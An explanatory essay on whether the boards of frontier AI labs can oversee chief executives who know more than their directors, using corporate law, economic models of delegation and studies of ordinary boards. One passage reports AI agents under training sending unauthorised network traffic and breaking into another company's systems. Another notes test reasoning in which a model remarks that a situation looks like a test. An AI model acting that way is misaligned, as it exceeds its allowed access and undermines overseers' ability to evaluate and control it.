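# Can an AI lab's board oversee a chief executive who is more capable than its directors?

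## What does it mean to oversee a more capable chief executive?

A board of directors is the group legally responsible for a company. It appoints the chief executive, sets their pay, questions how the business is going and approves the largest decisions. If it loses confidence in the chief executive, it can dismiss and replace them. Most directors have jobs elsewhere and meet every few months, while the chief executive runs the company every day.

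Board oversight is unusually difficult at frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Their chief executives often understand the technology better than the directors do. They also decide much of what the directors hear, and staff and investors may side with the chief executive in a dispute. Oversight matters to people beyond the shareholders, because a badly judged release can harm them too.

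### What a board is for

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its law is a fair guide to the basics of corporate governance. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* places a company's business under the direction of its board, unless the company's founding charter provides otherwise. Shareholders elect the directors and can usually remove them with a majority of the votes, but they do not run the company. *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide to these rules, lists long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executives among the board's own decisions.

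A board can satisfy Delaware law while relying almost entirely on information from the chief executive's team. Directors need to review only the information that matters to the decision in front of them, and the law fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers. Directors must still read those reports critically, but a court will usually fault their care only if it finds gross negligence.

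Economists call the party who does a task the agent, and the party on whose behalf they do it the principal. Here the board is the principal and the chief executive is the agent. (Strictly, the executive acts for the company, and the board directs the work on the company's behalf. The directors are themselves agents for the shareholders, as a lawyers' practice note, *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), explains.) These roles don't depend on skill, so a founder who knows the business better than anyone and wins every argument in the boardroom is still, in law, the agent.

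### Proposing and approving

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the economists Fama and Jensen (1983) gave an influential account of what a principal adds when the agent knows more. They divided a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and checking how it went and handing out rewards accordingly. They grouped proposing and carrying out as "decision management", and approving and checking (ratification and monitoring, in their terms) as "decision control".

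They argued that organisations separate management from control whenever the people who run them do not bear most of the financial consequences, so no one person has full say over any decision. They found this pattern in large companies, large professional partnerships, mutual insurers and nonprofits. Each had some kind of board at the top with the power to hire, fire and pay managers, and to approve and monitor their decisions.

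The division between executives who propose decisions and directors who review them assumes that the two groups don't know the same things. Much of what matters in a large organisation is what Fama and Jensen called specific information, detailed knowledge that is hard to pass from one person to another. It makes sense for the people who have this knowledge to make the proposals. The board is useful because it lets someone other than the proposer review them.

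The board still needs some knowledge of its own, though. The two economists expected a company's own managers to be the most influential directors, because managers have the specific information. They also expected lower-level managers to tell the board about the people at the top. They expected that the company could fire a senior manager only with the board's consent, so that a manager who spoke up would not have to fear the chief executive. Without such a channel, the board approves proposals based only on what the person proposing them says.

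Fama and Jensen accepted that in some companies with a dominant chief executive, the separation between management and oversight has really gone, and they predicted that these companies would lose out to competitors. More often, they thought, an executive who seems to dominate is simply good at working with the board, and they noted that newspapers regularly report boards removing such executives. This is a theory of which organisations survive, with illustrations, and they did not measure how well any board performed. It also relies on the threat that, if a board fails, an outsider can buy up the shares and replace the management. That threat is weak where the shares do not trade, and absent where one person holds most of the votes. Competition hurts a company that wastes its owners' money, but it may not hurt one whose mistakes harm people outside the company.

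### Three gaps

Suppose a lab's chief executive asks the board to approve releasing a new model next week. The directors could be at a disadvantage in any of three ways, which people tend to treat as one.

The first is a capability gap, where the executive judges some matters better than the directors could even with the same facts. Suppose the board receives every test result. The results show that the model behaves well in safety tests, but its written reasoning sometimes includes remarks that the situation looks like a test. The executive believes the good behaviour will carry over to ordinary use. A director who spent her career in banking cannot tell whether that belief is sound, and more documents will not help her.

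An information gap, by contrast, exists when the executive knows facts that the directors don't. The directors see slides showing that the model passed its tests, but aren't told that the safety team asked for three more weeks and did not get them. The banker on the board would immediately understand why that matters if she knew about it.

There is also a power gap when the directors cannot enforce their decisions. They may have the facts, understand them and vote no, but then the senior researchers threaten to resign, the investors threaten to withhold the next round of money, or a shareholder with a majority of the votes replaces the directors.

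Any one of the three gaps can lead the board to a wrong decision, even when the other two are closed. If only the capability gap is open, the board has complete information and real authority and acts in good faith, but it can still misjudge the evidence. It may approve a dangerous model, or it may block a harmless one because a result sounded alarming. If it blocks a harmless model, the executive will find it easier to dismiss the board's next objection.

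If only the information gap is open, a board of experts reasons well from incomplete information and confidently approves the release. The minutes look exemplary, and the directors' expertise makes the approval seem more credible than it should.

If the power gap is the only gap, the board correctly decides against releasing the model, but the company releases it anyway, perhaps two weeks later and under new directors. Directors who expect to lose may instead never call a vote to block the release, and the record then shows a unanimous approval that outsiders can't distinguish from agreement.

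It helps to keep the gaps separate because fixing one doesn't necessarily fix another. Adding a computer scientist to the board won't help if the board never sees a crucial memo, and giving an inspector full access to the company won't help directors who would lose any confrontation with the chief executive. It can also be hard to tell which gap is present. An executive who tells the directors that a matter is too technical for them may be describing a capability gap or hiding an information gap.

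Unlike the executive in the example, a real chief executive may not ask the board at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published safety policies of twelve AI developers and found board-level oversight by a risk committee at only three. At most of the twelve, the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead, without much challenge from the board. The grades cover written policies, and a board may do more than its company's policy requires. But where no rule requires the decision to go to the board, the directors may not learn of a release until after it has happened.

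### What counts as meaningful oversight

A workable definition comes from a position paper on who has the authority to halt frontier AI. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, use the word "control", and they have regulators, investors and ordinary users of AI in mind as well as companies. Boards are one link in a long chain. In their account, control exists when identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome, and when those people must answer for failing to do so. Applied to a board, that is what "meaningful oversight" will mean here. (Three of the four authors work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. That is a reason for some caution about their proposals, and less of one about the definition.)

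In the model release example, the directors can detect the problem only if they learn of the safety team's request without relying on the executive to tell them. To challenge the decision, they need to ask questions and get real answers before they vote. To stop it, they need a binding vote before the release. Directors who keep quiet must also face some consequence. A board that lacks any one of these has no real oversight, even if it is strong on the other three. Rosenbacke and colleagues do not count the ability to warn, audit or recommend a halt as control, so a board that only sends the executive a letter of concern does not meet their standard.

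They list four things that people need to exercise control: information, authority, independence and time. Skill is not on the list, although they concede elsewhere that an overseer may depend on the organisation for expertise. The omission fits their examples. In discussing one of them, the jury, they write that the right to say no "was never reserved for experts".

### The patient and the surgeon

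Directors can oversee a chief executive without knowing how to train a model, just as a patient can dismiss a surgeon without being able to operate. The patient can get a second opinion, look up the surgeon's record, notice that he dodges her questions, and see how she feels a month after the operation. Similarly, directors can hire outside evaluators, compare last year's promises with what happened, notice when a plain question gets a vague answer, and ask why the head of safety left. They are judging a person over time, which is much easier than judging a single technical decision in advance.

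So oversight does not require directors to match the executive's knowledge or ability. But the patient has advantages that a lab's board may lack. She learns the results of her operation fairly soon, they are fairly clear, and if they are bad she can usually go to another surgeon.

Results at a lab can come late. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in May 2026, engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents that the company was training and testing. Although the engineers were specialists with full access to the evidence, they did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, about two months later. That summer the agents also broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A board told everything the engineers knew in May would have understood no more than they did, and a board that meets every few months might not have heard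 about the incident until the autumn.

Outcomes can also be ambiguous. A surgeon performs the same operation hundreds of times, whereas a lab releases a handful of models, each unlike the last. If no harm is reported in the year after a release, the model may have been safe, the company may have been lucky, or nobody may have been looking. Even a surgeon's death rate can be misleading, because he can keep it down by turning away the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that a review should judge how people made the decision: whether they disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. A director without technical training can check much of this.

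The comparison with a surgeon fails most badly when nobody can reverse the result, since dismissing the surgeon doesn't help a patient who has died. A lab that offers a model only through its own servers can withdraw it, though it can't undo harm already done, but a lab that publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) can't recall the copies. Control over decisions like this exists only if somebody can prevent or limit them beforehand. At that point there is no outcome to learn from, so the capability gap matters in full again. The directors must rely on a forecast, either their own or that of someone they have good reason to trust, and the person with the best claim to expertise is usually the one asking for approval.

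Another difference is that the patient bears the consequences herself and so has every reason to pay attention, while most of the people a dangerous model could hurt have no seat on the board.

### How much attention directors pay

Holden Karnofsky has sat on several nonprofit boards and dealt with many others as a grant-maker. In *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, he describes a typical board as having three to ten members, who meet every few months and follow an agenda that the staff, especially the chief executive, largely write. A majority can do anything, including dissolve the organisation. Yet members tend to give the role only a few hours a year and often know almost nothing about the organisation. Most boards he has seen end up either meddling in whatever the chief executive happens to mention or approving whatever the chief executive suggests.

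Karnofsky thinks directors should do less and do it properly. The board's first duty is to judge the chief executive's performance. It should also not defer to the chief executive on its own membership, on decisions that would shrink its powers, or on large, irreversible risks, because replacing the chief executive after a collapse would not repair it. On everything else, directors should offer advice without interfering. For the irreversible risks, he suggests something like one hour of full-board time a year, and more if about a third of the directors see a serious problem. That may be enough for a charity, but a lab that releases several major models a year would need more, because the first release alone would take up the hour.

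Directors also get little feedback. An organisation can go for years without a serious question about its chief executive, so the board rarely practises the task that matters most. Karnofsky is not sure he has ever seen a board regularly and formally review each member. Employees know far more than the directors but find them remote, and many hold back even when a director promises anonymity. Karnofsky recommends naming one director to talk to staff in confidence and routinely holding closed sessions without the chief executive, so that nobody signals a complaint by asking for one.

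He thinks an organisation can hire experts to advise it, and needs one on the board only when directors must form their own view of a technical subject to judge the chief executive. That is rare at most charities but seems to be normal at an AI lab.

All this is one man's experience, without named examples, and he guesses that about half of it applies to companies. Directors of an ordinary company at least know what they are jointly meant to maximise, and shareholders can replace them if they fail. A commenter on *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* on the forum LessWrong objected that boards are not the only check on a chief executive, since large funders have enormous power over small organisations and often investigate them thoroughly. AI labs have large funders too, but funders look after their own interests, and Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the funders of frontier AI have mostly bet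 on speed.

At OpenAI, Sam Altman answers to a company board that operates under a charity, the OpenAI Foundation (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*). Dario Amodei answers to Anthropic's board, and a separate trust elects the majority of its members. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so Demis Hassabis works under Alphabet's board. Meta's board oversees Mark Zuckerberg, who holds shares with extra votes. xAI has merged into SpaceX, where Elon Musk is chief executive, chairs the board and holds more than 82 percent of the votes (AFP, *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'*, 2026). SpaceX's board cannot remove him without the consent of a class of shareholders that he controls (Wang and Binnie, *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*, 2026).

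## What can a less informed overseer achieve in theory?

Economists have several simple models of an overseer who knows less than the person they oversee. Each reduces a board to a few people and a single decision, so the numbers don't apply literally to a real one. The models are useful because they show which assumptions lead to which conclusions, and we can then ask whether those assumptions hold at an AI lab.

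### Who really decides

Directors have the legal right to decide, but they may not control what happens. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. Their first example is a board and its management.

In their model, the executive studies a set of projects and recommends one. The board can always overrule the recommendation. But at least one project is very bad, and a board that hasn't studied them can't tell which. It would be reckless for the board to pick one itself, and accepting the recommendation is safer as long as the executive's interests overlap somewhat with the board's. The uninformed board therefore approves whatever the executive proposes, and real authority passes to the executive.

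Call the chance that the board learns what the projects are worth E, and the chance that the executive does e. With probability E, the board picks its own favourite, worth B. With probability (1 − E)e, only the executive knows, and the board approves the executive's favourite, which is worth a fraction α of B to the board on average. Before counting the cost of the directors' time, the board can expect:

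EB + (1 − E)eαB

If the executive is informed 90 percent of the time and the board 10 percent, the executive makes 81 percent of the decisions and the board 10 percent. In the remaining 9 percent, neither knows enough to act.

A board may do worse by learning as much as it can, because the executive also has to work to become informed, and that work pays off mainly when the board doesn't step in. In the model, the executive's reward for learning is proportional to 1 − E, where E is the probability that the board is ready to overrule, so the executive tries less hard as E rises.

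As an invented example, let B be 100 and α be 0.8, and suppose that each percentage point added to the board's chance of being informed takes one off the executive's. A board that is informed 10 percent of the time can expect about 75. At 50 percent it can expect only 70, because the executive's chance has dropped from 90 to 50 percent. At 90 percent it can expect about 91.

This argument is about preserving initiative, though, and few people worry that the chief executives of AI labs lack it. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with one of monitoring, in which both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong, such as embezzling money or cheating on taxes. In that case, closer checking makes people behave better. A lab's board both reviews research plans and monitors for misconduct. Second-guessing every research direction may discourage good ideas, but checking whether the executive left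 a failed safety test out of the slides carries no comparable risk.

Time pressure also gives the executive more real authority. In a version of the model where the board investigates only after receiving a proposal and delay costs money, the board investigates less when the decision is more urgent. Aghion and Tirole suggest that an executive whose project doesn't suit the board might therefore want to submit it late. A sensible board would treat lateness as a warning, so directors who first hear of a model release a week beforehand should probably ask why they weren't told earlier.

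Even a board that can't tell projects apart can use its formal authority to avoid a bad one, if it can verify what the executive shows it. Aghion and Tirole describe a case where one of the possible projects would lose the board money. The board can refuse to approve anything until the executive provides evidence that rules out the losing project, though it still can't tell which of the remaining projects is best.

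### How much an executive can credibly say

The board often can't verify what the executive tells it. Suppose it must decide how long a new model stays in testing, from 0 to 100 days. The executive knows how many days the model needs, but the board knows only that every number is equally likely. The executive always wants five days fewer than the board would want if it knew too, perhaps because a competitor is about to release something similar. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk because the executive faces no penalty for false statements.

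An exact figure would be worthless to the board. If the directors believed it, the executive would subtract five days. The directors would learn to add five back, and the executive would subtract more. A vague statement can survive, however. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in equilibrium the speaker in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (Their proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected in a corrigendum, but the theorem stands.)

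With a bias of five days, the executive can credibly report at most three ranges: up to 53 days, 53 to 87, and more than 87. The directors choose the middle of the range they hear, so they order 27, 70 or 93 days of testing. Suppose the model needs 60 days and the executive would like 55. A truthful report leads to 70 days, which is 15 more than the executive wants. Claiming that the model belongs in the lowest range would lead to 27 days, which is 28 fewer than the executive wants, so the executive prefers to tell the truth.

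The lowest range of testing times is also the widest. The executive would most like the board to believe that the model needs little testing, so a claim that it does is the least precise. The executive can be more precise when admitting that the model needs a lot of testing.

To write this generally, treat the whole range as 1 instead of 100 days and call the bias b, so that five days is 0.05. The number of ranges N is the largest whole number for which

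2N(N − 1)b < 1

At b = 0.05 the left side is 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so N is 3. This is the best case, since the two parties can also settle into exchanging less information.

Now suppose the board's loss is the square of its error, so that an error twice as large does four times the damage. Its average loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain if all the ranges were equally wide, and the second is the uncertainty added because they are unequal. At b = 0.05 the total is about 0.016, which corresponds to a typical error of 13 days.

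### Keeping the decision or giving it away

Instead of asking for advice, the board could let the executive set the testing period. The executive's choice would be off by only the five days, so the board's loss would be b², or 0.0025. That is less than a sixth of the loss when the board hears the executive's advice and then decides for itself.

If the executive instead wants 30 days fewer than the board does, the board does better by deciding itself than by delegating. Two ranges are possible only if 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.3 is below 1. It is 1.2, so N is 1 and the executive can't credibly tell the board anything. Without information, the board orders 50 days every time and loses 1/12, or about 0.083, compared with 0.09 if it delegates.

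| Bias in days | Ranges the executive can report | Loss if the board decides | Loss if the executive decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 27 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Delegating and keeping control work equally well when the executive's bias is about 29 days. This follows from a rule that Harris and Raviv (2005) derive in a draft of *A Theory of Board Control and Size*. Directors with no information of their own should delegate when the executive's bias is smaller than the standard deviation of what the executive knows (a measure of how widely the right answer varies). Dessein (2000), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, had already argued that an overseer may give up control in order to use information that the organisation already has. He concluded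 that delegation is better whenever the adviser's statements would carry any information at all. At a bias of 27 days, delegation is better even though such statements would carry no information.

This result suggests that directors should leave most decisions to an expert executive who roughly shares their aims, because they lose more by acting on partial knowledge than they gain by correcting the executive's small bias.

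But this depends on the directors knowing how large the executive's bias is. Suppose they think it is equally likely to be 5 days or 50. Their average loss from delegating is then 0.126, which is worse than deciding in ignorance, because squaring the bias makes the large one count far more than the small one. Directors of an AI lab are probably closer to this position. They can see that competition pushes the executive towards speed, but can't easily tell how far the executive has moved from what they want.

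The board can also delegate the decision within limits. Harris and Raviv note in a footnote that outside directors with no private information do best to delegate with a limit that sometimes constrains the executive. In the testing example, if the executive has a 30-day bias, the board could require at least 30 days of testing and let the executive choose any period above that. The board's loss would fall to 0.054, compared with 0.083 for deciding alone and 0.09 for full delegation. The board can set this minimum without relying on what the executive says about a particular model, though someone has to make sure that the company observes it.

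A board could also use an intermediary. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears from a junior official only through a senior one. If the two officials lean in opposite directions, the minister can learn more from the filtered report than from talking to the junior official directly, and for some degrees of disagreement does better by keeping the decision than by delegating it. At a lab, a head of safety who is more cautious than the board might serve a similar purpose, but only if the chief executive can't decide what the head of safety passes on.

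All the results so far assume cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which people can withhold facts but can't fake them. If a lab's test logs are hard to forge, a board that asks for the logs is in a much better position than one that asks for a briefing, because it can treat a refusal as bad news. But the board has to know that the logs exist, since it can't conclude anything from not seeing the results of a test it has never heard of.

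### Rare disasters

In the testing example, an executive who decides alone always misses the board's preferred date by five days. If the board listens to the executive and then decides for itself, its error ranges from almost nothing to 27 days. Dessein lists the overseer's aversion to risk among the factors that affect the value of delegation. A board that dislikes uncertainty would have even more reason to delegate in this example.

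The result might not hold if the executive and the board sometimes disagreed by much more than five days. The model rules this out by assuming that their disagreement is the same size in every situation. Aghion and Tirole allow for it in a footnote, where they explain that an overseer might refuse to delegate fully because the agent could impose very bad decisions in some circumstances. At a lab, the executive might be sensible about a hundred ordinary releases and then insist on releasing the one model that should never be released.

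With a bias of five days, delegation reduces the board's loss by about 0.0134 per decision, on a scale where getting the testing period wrong by the full 100 days is a loss of 1. Suppose that once in a thousand decisions the executive would cause a disaster that the board would have prevented. Delegation then has no advantage if the loss from the disaster is more than 13.4. If the disaster is a thousand times as bad as a 100-day error, a chance of one in 75,000 per decision is enough to cancel the advantage.

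With losses this large, the comparison depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure well. Only disasters that the board would have prevented belong in the calculation. If the directors would have approved the release on the same evidence, they gain nothing by keeping the decision, and their worse judgement still does harm in ordinary cases. So the risk of catastrophe is a reason for board control only if the directors, or someone they rely on, can recognise a dangerous case or at least apply a limit that rules it out.

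Aghion and Tirole describe a compromise in which the agent starts without permission and the principal steps in later, at a cost, only if the losses prove large. This would suit the release of an AI model that the lab can withdraw from its own servers, but it doesn't help once the lab has published the weights.

The formula also measures only what the directors care about. If they give little weight to harm outside the company, they will delegate more readily than is good for the public, even if they calculate correctly.

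### Tougher boards may hear less

So far, the executive has considered only how the directors will use the information in a single decision. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) adds the concern that they may also use it in other ways. In its model, the board both advises and monitors the chief executive, and does both better when it knows more. An executive who shares information therefore gets better advice but also more interference.

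In a 2005 working paper by Adams and Ferreira, monitoring means trying to take over the choice of project, and the board chooses how hard to try. The board's independence is I, from 0 to 1, the executive's bias is g, and σ² is the uncertainty that would remain after the board gave its advice. A board without the executive's information monitors with intensity Ig², while a board that has it monitors with intensity I(σ² + g²), because directors who know which project to choose gain more from taking control. With a bias of 0.05, the informed board monitors about seven times as hard as the uninformed one.

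The executive weighs the benefit of better-informed decisions against the expected loss of control. An executive who values control highly enough shares the information if and only if the board's independence is below some threshold. Shareholders who want the information may therefore do best with a board that is less independent than they would otherwise choose.

In this model, directors are "independent" if they find it easy to challenge the executive. The word usually means that they have no job at the company or material financial tie to it. A director can meet that usual definition and still be reluctant to challenge the executive, with good reason. Adams and Ferreira quote Joseph Bower, who wrote that overruling a chief executive by a formal vote is "tantamount to firing" them.

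In the model, when the executive is nearly always the only one who knows the relevant facts, shareholders never choose a board that the executive refuses to talk to, because such a board could do almost nothing. They accept a friendlier board if the executive won't talk otherwise. For an AI lab, this would mean that the directors who most need information should be the most careful not to seem threatening.

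But the conclusion follows only because the board has no other good way to get the information. If the directors could learn the same facts from someone else, the executive's silence would hurt them less and they would have less reason to be friendly. The model also measures success by shareholder value, so a friendly board that gives excellent advice on a profitable but dangerous release would count as a success.

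Adams and Ferreira also consider giving the jobs of advising and monitoring the executive to different bodies, as several European countries do with separate management and supervisory boards. The executive can then speak openly to the advisers without strengthening the monitors. Adams and Ferreira suggest that an audit committee may partly separate the two jobs within a single board. They thought it would be hard to test how much executives tell their boards, so this part of the theory rests mostly on its plausibility.

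Harris and Raviv (2008) reach the related conclusion that shareholders are sometimes better off when insiders control the board. In their draft's model, insiders know some of the relevant facts, and outside directors can learn others, but only with effort. Neither side tells the other everything because the insiders want the company to be larger than is most profitable.

Putting insiders in control of the board can have two advantages. Insiders make better use of what they know, and outsiders have more reason to study. Outsiders who control the board can make decisions without studying them first, but insiders in control won't hand a decision to outsiders who know nothing about it, so outsiders who want influence have to learn.

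Adding more outsiders doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Directors in the model share what they learn, so each one's work matters only if nobody else has done it. If every director has a 30 percent chance of mastering an issue, a member of a three-person group who masters it will be the only one to do so about half the time. In a group of eight that falls to about 8 percent, so each director has less reason to do the reading and will tend to do less of it. A larger board can still be better informed overall.

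Harris and Raviv also discuss a more encouraging model by Gillette and others, in which outside directors know nothing about the projects but can veto them. Insiders want to approve every project, and the average project loses money. The model predicts that either outsiders veto everything or only the good projects pass. When people played this game in experiments, only the good projects nearly always passed. Harris and Raviv suspect that this result would disappear if the average project were profitable, because outsiders would then approve everything. A successful lab is probably closer to that case, since most of its releases have gone well and its board is used to approving them.

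### Bargaining over board seats

All of these models take the directors' willingness to challenge the executive as given or let the shareholders choose it, but in practice chief executives often influence who joins the board. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) treats the filling of each vacancy as a negotiation, open or unspoken, between the executive and the existing directors. The executive's bargaining power comes from how able the directors think the executive is compared with possible replacements.

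In their model, the board looks at the company's results and decides whether to pay for further information about the executive before keeping or replacing them. More independent boards are more willing to pay. Good results raise the directors' opinion of the executive, who can use this to get directors appointed who are less independent. The new board then investigates less. So an executive who has done well can later face weaker oversight, even if no one has broken a rule or acted in bad faith.

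This could be a serious problem at a frontier lab, because few people have run one and a lab's investors and senior staff may have joined because of its founder. If the directors believe that no successor would be nearly as good, the executive can ask for a great deal. Commercial success also raises the executive's standing, but it is weak evidence of how they would handle a rare, dangerous decision.

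The same theory explains how some boards remain effective. An executive has little bargaining power if their results are mediocre or the company has an obvious internal successor. A board therefore strengthens its position by keeping good candidates ready, even if it never appoints any of them.

It also makes simple comparisons between boards unreliable. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008) warn in their survey of the research, *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, that an apparently bad board may be the best available solution to a company's particular problems. People should ask why the company chose it before recommending a different one. At a lab, the reason might be that the executive had the power to insist on it. Requiring more independent directors would then limit the choice of candidates without changing the executive's bargaining power.

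### When checking deters misreporting

Adams and colleagues doubt that a board can directly detect serious misconduct by management. They think the board depends at best on outside auditors, regulators and sometimes the press, although it can help indirectly by choosing the auditor and overseeing how the company reports. A simple illustrative calculation, not taken from any of these papers, shows what such checking must achieve.

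Suppose an executive would gain G by misreporting something to the board. An audit takes place with probability p. If it does, it detects the misreporting with probability q, and detection costs the executive L. An executive who weighs only these costs and benefits will report honestly if

p × q × L ≥ G

Suppose the chief executive gains 10 from misreporting and loses 40 if an audit detects it. If audits detect half of all misreporting, the board needs to audit half of all reports to make the expected penalty equal the gain (0.5 × 0.5 × 40 = 10). If audits detect only a fifth, the expected penalty is 8 even when the board audits every report, which is still less than the gain.

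The capability gap lowers q because an auditor may have the evidence and fail to understand it. The information gap also lowers q if the executive's staff choose which files the auditor sees, because even a world-class specialist may then find nothing. More frequent audits of the same kind would not help much in either case.

The power gap lowers L because the executive will discount even a severe penalty such as dismissal if investors and staff are likely to reverse it. Suppose a penalty of 40 has only a 50% chance of being upheld. L is then effectively 20, and with q at 0.5 the board would have to audit every time. If the chance is 25%, even auditing every time is not enough at that detection rate.

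G can also change. A release that decides whether the company gets its next round of funding is worth more to the executive than an ordinary one, so an audit system that works for ordinary releases may fail for the most important ones. The board can respond by auditing large decisions more often. If auditing all of them is still not enough, it has to improve the audits or make the penalty more credible.

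The calculation applies only to an executive who knows the truth and hides it. No penalty will deter an executive who sincerely misjudges the model, because that executive believes the report is accurate. An audit can still catch the mistake, provided the auditor understands the evidence better than the executive does.

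## What do studies of ordinary boards show?

Theories of how directors behave are hard to test because companies keep their board meetings private. Most researchers therefore compare who sits on a board with public information such as profits, executive pay and how often chief executives lose their jobs. A link between the two doesn't prove that the board caused the results, because a company may change its board in response to bad results.

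### What directors do in meetings

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What do boards really do?*, studied the board minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The directors disagreed with their chief executive only 2.5 percent of the time. They asked for more information or an update on 8 percent of issues and took an initiative of their own on 8.1 percent. On 99 percent of issues, they had only one option to consider.

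The directors look more active when counted by meeting, because each meeting covered several issues. In 63 percent of meetings, the board at least once asked for more information, took an initiative, or voted differently from how the chief executive wanted. The two economists conclude that the boards were active monitors.

Voting records also leave out much of what happens between a board and an executive. An earlier version of the study, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's *What do Boards Really Do?* (2011), describes two boards that each thought the proposed budget was far too large. One demanded a new budget with deep cuts. At the other company, the chief executive answered that meddling with the budget came close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved the budget. The statistics count that approval as agreement, though it is a small example of a power gap between a chief executive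 and a board.

Another chief executive was good at starting projects and bad at running the company. When the operating figures became bad enough, he stopped reporting them to the board. Many months later the directors agreed among themselves that he was the wrong person for the job and told him so, and he found a position elsewhere. The board had eventually acted, but the company publicly thanked him for his contribution, so an outsider would have recorded a voluntary departure.

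The directors were least comfortable when they had to settle a technical question themselves. At one company, experts disagreed about which assumptions to use in the accounts, and the choice greatly changed the results. The directors refused to choose and told the experts to agree on one set. They took a position only after the dispute had lasted several months and they had no alternative.

Boards wholly or partly rejected 4.5 percent of proposals about personnel and benefits, but only 1 percent of those about the business itself. Directors may feel more able to judge a pay rise than a business plan, although the study doesn't test this.

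Government ministers appointed these directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting, so they may have behaved differently from directors elsewhere. The minutes also leave out private conversations. A low rate of disagreement could mean either that the executive proposes only what the directors will accept or that the directors accept whatever the executive proposes.

### When outside directors help

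The study closest to the problem of AI labs is *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010). It found that adding outside directors improves a company's performance when outsiders can easily learn about the company, and worsens it when learning is difficult.

The economists used a change in American rules to get around the problem of companies choosing their own boards. After accounting scandals in the early 2000s, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required companies to have audit committees made up entirely of independent directors, and the stock exchanges required independent majorities on boards. Companies that didn't already comply had to bring in outsiders, so the economists could compare them with those that did.

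*When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, a 2007 draft by Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, covers 2,897 companies between 1996 and 2005. It measures how hard it is to get information about a company by the number of financial analysts who follow it, how far off their earnings forecasts are and how much they disagree.

On average, adding outsiders made no clear difference, but this average combined two large, opposite effects. Raising the outsiders' share of the board by ten percentage points was associated with a return on assets about 2.9 points higher where information was easy to get, and 3.9 points lower where it was hard to get. The average board had ten members, so a ten-point change is roughly one seat.

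The draft's estimates also imply that the same seat raised stock returns over the period by 88 percent in one group and cut them by 69 percent in the other. It is hard to believe that one director matters so much, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size. The method assumes that, apart from their boards, companies that didn't yet comply with the new rules differed from the rest in no way that affected later performance.

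A frontier lab looks like a company whose information is hard for outsiders to get, since much of what matters about its models is unpublished and technical. That would be discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix a lab by adding outside directors. But analysts' forecasts are a poor measure of what a director can learn, because a director can ask for documents and question staff, which an analyst usually can't. The difficulty of getting information may also change once outsiders join the board. *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* (Armstrong, Core and Guay, 2013) describes the argument, made in one branch of research, that independent directors can themselves change how transparent a company is.

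"Performance" here also means profit and market value, so the finding doesn't show whether outsiders make a company's products safer.

### Directors who arrived after the chief executive

Even an independent director may owe their seat to the chief executive. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) call directors co-opted if they joined after the current chief executive took office. In their sample of companies from the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, an average of 47 percent of the board was co-opted between 1996 and 2010.

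Boards are more likely to dismiss a chief executive after poor results. In this study, an increase of one standard deviation in co-option weakened that link by about two-thirds. To illustrate with invented numbers, if bad results normally added six percentage points to the chance of dismissal, they would add only two at a company whose board was one standard deviation more co-opted. Chief executives with more co-opted boards also earned more, and their companies spent more on buildings and equipment.

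The share of independent directors explained little once the economists took co-option into account. Boards tended to monitor more closely when a larger share of their directors were independent and had joined before the chief executive took office. Such directors made up only about 35 percent of the average board.

Sarbanes-Oxley and the exchange rules increased board independence but also increased co-option, because companies that needed more independent directors recruited them under the serving chief executive. Coles and his colleagues use this increase in co-option to test whether it causes weaker monitoring, and the results mostly hold up.

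Their measure of dismissal is rough, because companies often present a sacking as a resignation. They count any chief executive who leaves before 60 as dismissed. Their measure of co-option also ignores how a director got the seat. A director whom hostile shareholders forced onto the board last year counts as co-opted, even though the chief executive may have fought the appointment.

Other researchers see advantages in co-option. *The bright side of co-opted boards* finds that it promotes innovation, because executives who worry less about losing their jobs can take more risks. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review of the field, describes both this view and the view that co-opted directors are more loyal to the chief executive than to shareholders. Researchers on both sides agree that co-opted boards are slower to dismiss a chief executive, but disagree about whether that is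 good for the company. This slowness is worrying in a board that must sometimes stop a risky project.

In *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, Miah and Hasan (2025) also link co-opted boards to rules that make a company harder to take over. Such rules weaken the threat of takeover, which Fama and Jensen relied on as a last resort when a board fails.

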